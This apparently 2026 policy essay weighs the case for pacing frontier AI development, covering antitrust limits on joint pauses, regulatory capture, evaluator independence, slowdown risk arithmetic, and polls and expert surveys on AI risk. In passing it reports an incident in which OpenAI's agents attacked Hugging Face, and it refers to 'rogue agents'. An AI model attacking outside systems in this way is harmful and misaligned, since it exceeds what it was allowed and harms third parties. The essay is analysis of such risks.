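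The first row of the table and the lost income add up to about 0.9 percentage points. If the risk at full speed is 10%, a year's delay has to remove about a tenth of it to be worthwhile. If the risk is 1%, the delay has to remove nearly all of it, and people who think the danger is that small are right to oppose waiting. A year in which safety researchers learn nothing would bring the same losses without saving anyone.

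Slowing capability research may also delay progress less than it seems. In Gan's model, halving capability research's share of compute, from 50% to 25%, lengthens the dangerous period only from 18 months to about 22, because companies keep adding chips. The smaller delay also means the slowdown offers less protection.

### Whether pacing protects the biggest companies

Critics on the left and the right suspect the calls for pacing are a bid for protection. The technology critic Cory Doctorow thinks AI companies lose money on every customer, lose more with each generation of models, and can't lock customers in. In *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026), he argues that a moratorium would rescue them by ending the competition. Two days later, in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (2026), he added that the American giants would love to stop competing with each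 other and be protected from China.

Doctorow may be wrong about profits, since Anthropic reportedly had two profitable quarters in a row before it went public. But his argument doesn't depend on the companies losing money. Any company in an expensive race would like its rivals to stop spending, which is also why Bueno de Mesquita expects firms to welcome common limits.

Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's venture capital partner, worries more about start-ups. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to small technology companies. They wrote this two years before the calls for pacing, and their firm makes its money from start-ups, but a fixed cost is indeed easier for a large company to bear than for a small one.

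GDPR shows how regulation can favour large companies without any lobbying. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after the law took effect, use of these suppliers fell by 15% for European visitors. Websites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, such as Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the change had faded by the end of 2018, though not among advertising suppliers.

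Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, because the government would require rivals to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already has. He also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf objects to the industry designing its own rules. He wants more regulation, with agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) holding AI companies liable for harm, which Horowitz would be unlikely to welcome.

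Amodei answers that whom a rule favours depends on its details. In August he wrote that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies down, according to Fortune (2026). Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier.

The thresholds largely support him. At $2 per chip-hour, the 32,000 H100 chips needed to reach California's computing threshold in 90 days would cost roughly $140 million for that one training run. The main duties also depend on revenue, so garage start-ups fall far below the thresholds. A speed limit that applied only to the leading companies would also help those behind them catch up, so a company seeking a monopoly would be unlikely to request one.

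The EU's threshold protects small companies less well because it is ten times lower and has no revenue test. A training run costing about $14 million can cross it, and that price falls as chips improve. Legislators would have to keep raising the threshold to spare newcomers, but better algorithms give them a reason to lower it.

Open-weight models are the hardest case for guardrails because once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor how they use it, add a filter or take it back. A law that required any of these for the most capable models would in effect forbid companies of any size from releasing them openly. Start-ups would keep today's open-weight models but might lose access to better ones, and they would have less bargaining power with OpenAI and Anthropic. The restriction is probably justified if a model really can help someone build a biological weapon, but if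 the danger is speculative, it mostly protects the companies that sell closed models.

A rule can be good even if a company profits from it. DuPont expected to sell substitutes for CFCs, and the treaty against CFCs still worked. A better test of a rule is whether outsiders set and enforce it, because companies that police their own slowdown can keep the savings and neglect the safety work.

### Why companies may not be allowed to agree

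Doctorow's suspicion has a parallel in American competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to restrict output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a joint pause could look like an agreement to restrict output, because competitors would be agreeing on when to stop developing and releasing products.

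Even a court that weighed the benefits might refuse to count safety among them. In 1978, when an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, the Supreme Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI developers because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from them. A company's lawyers still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages, and state attorneys general can sue whatever the federal government decides.

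The legal risk grows with the strength of the agreement. A company that pauses by itself is legally safe because it has agreed to nothing, but its rivals can carry on. Companies could each sign a contract with the same auditor, who would tell them all to pause if one company's model failed a test. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failure would still stop another's work. A formal pact between the companies is the riskiest option, and the monitoring and penalties that would make it credible would also help a plaintiff prove that it existed.

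Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including the employees' letter of July and the favourable replies Altman, Musk and Hassabis gave Amodei the day he published (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

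The plaintiffs may struggle to show that there was an agreement, because praising a competitor's essay is very different from making a deal. They don't object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption. The claim that customers would lose is also debatable. In Gan's model, a shared limit on research frees compute for serving customers but delays better AI models. The model doesn't include prices and can't show which of these effects matters more to subscribers.

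The suit can deter cooperation even if it fails. Just Security reports that company lawyers already hesitate to let researchers contact their counterparts elsewhere about security problems, and that small start-ups can least afford the legal review. This may be partly why Anthropic has taken steps such as the six-week delay on its own.

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies needn't wait for a waiver to begin those conversations. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. According to the Mercatus Center, the Justice Department and the FTC have been asking since February 2026 for comments on new guidance about collaboration between competitors. The guidance could explain when courts should weigh a safety agreement's benefits,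 though it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs.

Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Such a law would also answer much of Karpf's objection, because public officials would set the limit. This is a good argument for legislation over private pacts, but until Congress acts, companies that agree among themselves to stop could still be accused of conspiring.

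### Pauses that help careless developers

A slowdown could make the world less safe if the work moved elsewhere. City Journal argued in the GPT-4 era that no global authority could stop AI and that humanity would be far less safe if America lost its lead by being cautious. Anthropic has similarly warned that a slowdown could leave everyone worse off if it lets the least cautious developers catch up.

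Suppose a careful developer would cause a catastrophe 5% of the time if it reached superintelligence first, and a careless one 20% of the time. If the careless developer has a 10% chance of getting there first, the total risk is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20%, or 6.5%. Now suppose the careful developer slows down and cuts its own risk to 2%. The total risk falls as long as the careless developer's chance of getting there first stays below 25%. If that chance rises to 30%, the total risk is 7.4%, which is higher than before the slowdown.

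A unilateral slowdown is safest when the careless rivals are far behind or few in number. Rules that cover everyone who sells in a market avoid part of the problem, because a developer can't escape the EU's AI Act or California's law by moving its headquarters. Limits on where companies may build are easier to escape. In Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, Holly Buck argues that a moratorium on new data centres would change where AI develops and who can use it, without halting it. Aaron Regunberg answers that a moratorium is a way to force companies to accept democratic control. That might work if the companies need American sites badly enough to make concessions, but a moratorium isn't a safety measure in itself.

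A complete pause in training also risks a sudden jump in capability when it ends. If companies kept buying chips at the rate in Gan's model, they would have four times as much compute after a year. A developer that used it all at once could skip past several levels of capability that nobody had tested. This is a reason to slow down steadily and to lift any pause in stages.

### Checks that reassure too much

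Guardrails can also make people overconfident. Karpf compares embedded evaluators to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. He asks who will pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn for similar work, they will eventually apply for jobs there, so they will be reluctant to offend the company. If the industry pays them well, they will depend on it for their income.

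This is a strong objection to voluntary evaluators, and METR's redacted report on Anthropic illustrates it. Remedies include paying evaluators from a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment, and banning them from going straight to work for a company they have inspected. Even evaluators who can't enforce anything are useful if the public knows how little they can do.

Developers may also race harder when safety improves, as the companies in Gan's model did when they had to spend more on it. In the same model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if nothing else changed, but companies respond by racing harder, so it falls only to 66%. Across the cases with more productive research, the extra racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. Safety work still helps in this model, but it helps more when a limit on speed stops companies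 from racing harder in response.

### The climber who is bound to fall

A more radical objection comes from three philosophers. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so anyone who gives it to her turns a broken ankle into a death. They argue that AI safety measures may be like the chalk, on four premises:

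1. A serious failure will happen sooner or later. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt the optimist's reason for rejecting the first premise, which is that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Safety depends on fallible people and devices, and each step closer to perfection is harder than the last, while doing damage takes no precision. AI could also help with defence, but if attack and defence stay roughly equal, attack will get ahead at some point, and the later that happens, the more harm it will do.

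The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Suppose an early failure would do 4 units of damage and a postponed one 16. If safety work also has a chance *s* of preventing failure for good, the expected damage with safety work is 16(1 − *s*), which is below 4 only when *s* is above 75%. That is a demanding standard, and it should worry anyone who relies on filters that only postpone failure. But the calculation leaves out what people gain from AI before the late failure. It also assumes that nobody can reduce the damage when that failure comes. If containment and backups cut the damage by more than three quarters, safety work is worthwhile even when *s* is zero.

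The argument also applies better to some guardrails than to others. It fits safety training and misuse filters, because they let a company sell a more powerful model with confidence. A fixed cap on capabilities does not meet the third premise, because it limits how powerful a model can become. Pacing falls between the two, since developers may use what they learn during a slowdown to justify going further than they otherwise would have.

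Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that a serious early failure might teach people something, but people can also learn from much less harmful incidents. Nobody died when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the incident wasn't a failure by their definition, yet both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training and tightened their containment that summer. Guardrails can limit the harm from a mistake while still letting developers learn from it, and duties to report incidents give other developers a chance to learn from it too.

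## What researchers, employees and the public say

Guardrails that delay cures or cost people income will last only if voters tolerate them. Polls are good evidence of whether voters will, and American pollsters keep getting similar answers when they ask about the pace of AI.

In an AP-NORC poll taken from 24 to 28 September 2026, 64% of American adults said AI in the United States was developing too quickly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Among Democrats the figure was 76%, and among Republicans 54%. Another 27% of adults thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). The poll is one of the better ones because its 2,140 respondents belong to a panel recruited by random sampling, while many cheaper polls rely on volunteers. In February, 63% had chosen "too quickly"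 in a Pew Research Center poll (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). The attack on Hugging Face and the calls for pacing came between the two polls and seem to have changed few minds.

Other polls differ more. The figure was 71% in a May Economist/YouGov poll, according to *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026), but only half in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters described in *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026). The September poll was for a new group launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against, so the lower figure doesn't come from an opponent of regulation.

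The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adults in June and July whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68% answered "too little" and 8% "too much". Even among Republicans, 58% answered "too little".

This support is broad but probably shallow. In the poll for Bores's group, AI ranked last among 13 issues that voters said they cared about, so a politician who ignores the majority may lose few votes. People seem to feel more strongly about data centres. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people in early spring and in summer, and found that opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who wanted more regulation of AI hardly changed.

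### How the question changes the answer

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a research group that favours safety rules, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. The respondents came from online panels that anyone can join. The table shows three of the results from the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
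| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% to 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% to 17% |

The ban would last until research proved such systems safe. It is much more popular than no regulation but much less popular than safety standards, so most of the 63% evidently wanted some control over AI more than they wanted a ban. Quoting only the last row would make the public look much more radical than it is. The institute also reports that 82% agreed companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. People tend to agree with statements read to them, and this one included no drawbacks.

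Opponents of regulation usually argue that it would make America fall behind China. None of the polls here asked directly whether America should slow down if China carries on, but a few came close. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority of the 2,702 registered voters polled by Change Research in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead to China. In March, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was light regulation or strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. Light regulation worried 43% more, strict rules worried 33% more, and about 23% were unsure.

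An older poll by America's New Majority Project measured how mentioning China changed opinion within a single group of voters. After they considered the threat of China leading the world in AI, the share who wanted America to develop it as fast as possible rose from 19% to 33%, but half still wanted limits. Mentioning China therefore somewhat reduces support for guardrails, though guardrails remain the more popular choice in these polls.

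These voters accepted stricter rules, which is easier than accepting a slowdown. If Scott Alexander's estimate is right, testing and reporting rules would shorten America's lead by a few days. A year's delay would eliminate it, and someone who accepts the rules might well refuse the delay. In a 2025 poll that Swartz cites, a majority wanted stricter rules and a majority also wanted to keep the American lead. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an earlier survey experiment, concluded that anyone warning the public about an arms race has to explain such trade-offs.

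In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 American adults, 36% said China was more advanced in AI and 12% said America was. The measurements of chips and models all put America ahead. American leadership in AI was extremely or very important to 43% of respondents, and mattered little or not at all to 22%.

Concern about jobs increases public support for restraint, while hope for medical advances probably reduces it. Annenberg found that 58% of people expected AI to harm employment over the next ten years and 12% expected it to help. For medical research, 57% expected a good effect and 16% a bad one. Annenberg didn't ask whether people would wait a year longer for a cure in return for safer AI, which is the trade that pacing may require.

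People who say AI is moving too fast may also want job protection, which safety rules can't give them. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, worries most about self-driving trucks taking his job. Embedded evaluators could stop every rogue agent at Anthropic without protecting him from that.

### Europe and China

Much less polling is available from other countries. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) draws on a January Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China and six in Europe. It focuses on military uses of AI, so it offers little evidence on whether Europeans want civilian development to slow down.

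In a survey published by the Jamestown Foundation, 80% of Chinese students at elite universities agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and the students ranked it lowest among possible threats to human survival. Yet about 85% wanted the government to regulate AI, and only 6% did not. Elite students don't represent the whole country, and Lawfare warns against taking Chinese enthusiasm for AI at face value because the state censors criticism. Public opinion also has less influence on whether China would join an agreement, since Xi doesn't face an election.

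### Do half of AI researchers expect a 10% chance of extinction?

Tristan Harris and others have often said that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. The claim goes back to a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which had 738 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on a larger survey from October 2023, which 2,778 researchers answered.

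The survey by Grace and colleagues asked each respondent two questions about such outcomes. One asked about "extremely bad" results such as human extinction. The other, which had three randomly assigned versions, asked about extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, which could leave everybody alive. The median answer was 5% for three of the four wordings and 10% for the other. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, so saying that half did is accurate for the wording that produced the highest answers but too high for the rest. For one version, the mean was 16.2% although the median was 5%, because a minority gave very high numbers.

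Only 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) took part. A commenter objected that researchers who weren't worried may not have opened it. If 45% of those who answered and 20% of those who didn't would put the risk at 10% or more, the share among everyone invited is about 24%.

In *FAQ*, Grace gives good reasons to think the bias is smaller than that. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer, 5%, as everyone else. The response rate was also not unusually low, since a larger survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of only 4%. Grace repeated the survey in 2024 but had not published the results when she wrote *FAQ*.

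### Newer expert forecasts

The newest forecasts come from selected panels and concern different events, so nobody should read them as an update of the 5%.

| Survey | Who answered | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 2,778 researchers, 15% of those invited | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median of 5% or 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | A standing panel of experts, no response rate given | AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 in which over a tenth of humanity dies within five years | Median of 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
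| Saeri and colleagues, published June 2026 | 272 experts from 37 countries | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, within five years | 18 of 24 kinds of risk judged more than 10% likely to become catastrophic |

The last row, which sounds the most alarming, comes from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, as summarised in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But an event can meet its definition of a catastrophe without killing anyone, and the $100 billion threshold is less than five times what Americans reported losing to cybercrime in 2025.

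The middle row, from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, bears most directly on pacing. The experts thought a catastrophe five times as likely by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is rapid rather than slow, and many explained that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. But in the slow scenario AI remains an assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans. Pacing would at most delay the more capable AI, so it might reduce the risk by much less than a factor of five.

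People's estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a 2023 study by the same institute, respondents who gave a percentage put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at a median of 5%. Those asked to answer in the form "1 in X" gave estimates about 750,000 times lower.

Experts disagree about how fast AI should advance. In 2023 researchers were divided on whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, though they broadly agreed that safety research deserved higher priority. Since then AI has started to automate its own development. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews on this subject with 25 leading researchers, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. They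 disagreed about what governments should do, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier companies. The academics may be less exposed to hype, or they may have seen less of what the newest models can do.

### Two statements and their signers

People choose whether to sign a statement, so signatories can seem far more worried than their profession as a whole. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an idea of the size of this effect. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered nearly the same question as the researchers surveyed in 2023. Before the event began, the audience's median answer was around 50%, ten times the researchers' median. Part of the gap may come from the two years between the surveys and small changes in the question.

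In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* quotes its two conditions for lifting the ban, "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. This mix is good evidence that the worry crosses political lines, but weak evidence about the technology, since most of the famous signers have no special knowledge of it. Because researchers disagree so widely, requiring scientific consensus could keep the ban in place for a very long time.

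The employees' letter of July 2026 asked only for government help in building the tools for a slowdown. On the first day it had 1,134 signers, all working at companies building frontier models, including Google, Meta, Thinking Machines, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signers by 2 August, including Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence.

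On the first day, 267 people signed *Pacing the Frontier* but kept their names off the public list. Some may have feared for their careers, but Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within a day or so.

Comments from some signers, quoted in The Decoder, show that they also disagreed with one another. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI, wanted the companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in. The letter shows that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but not how many would use it or what their thousands of colleagues who didn't sign think.

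### Estimates from inside the companies

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Evan Hubinger said he put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites this estimate and two higher ones. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance at about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

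Estimates like Hubinger's are best treated as testimony. He leads alignment science at Anthropic and has seen evidence that outsiders have not, so his worry deserves attention. But he did not derive his figure from a method that others could check, and people with similar access give very different figures. Reporters are also more likely to quote an employee who says 70% than one who says 0.1%.

The next table spreads three of the estimates evenly over their periods. The comparison is crude, because the risk would probably change from year to year and the first estimate is for a disaster less severe than extinction.

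| Estimate | Risk per year |
|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's median expert, if progress is rapid: 10% by 2100 | 0.14% |
| Hubinger: at least 10% within a decade | at least 1% |
| Williams: 70% within three years, without regulation or a slowdown | 33% |

In the example based on Fudenberg and Koh, pacing can't last below 5% a year, and perpetual racing can't be an equilibrium above 15%. The first estimate is far below the lower cutoff and the third is far above the upper one, so they imply opposite answers about whether companies will restrain themselves without a law. Averaging them would hide that disagreement. Better tests of whether developers can control their current models would narrow the range more than another survey would.
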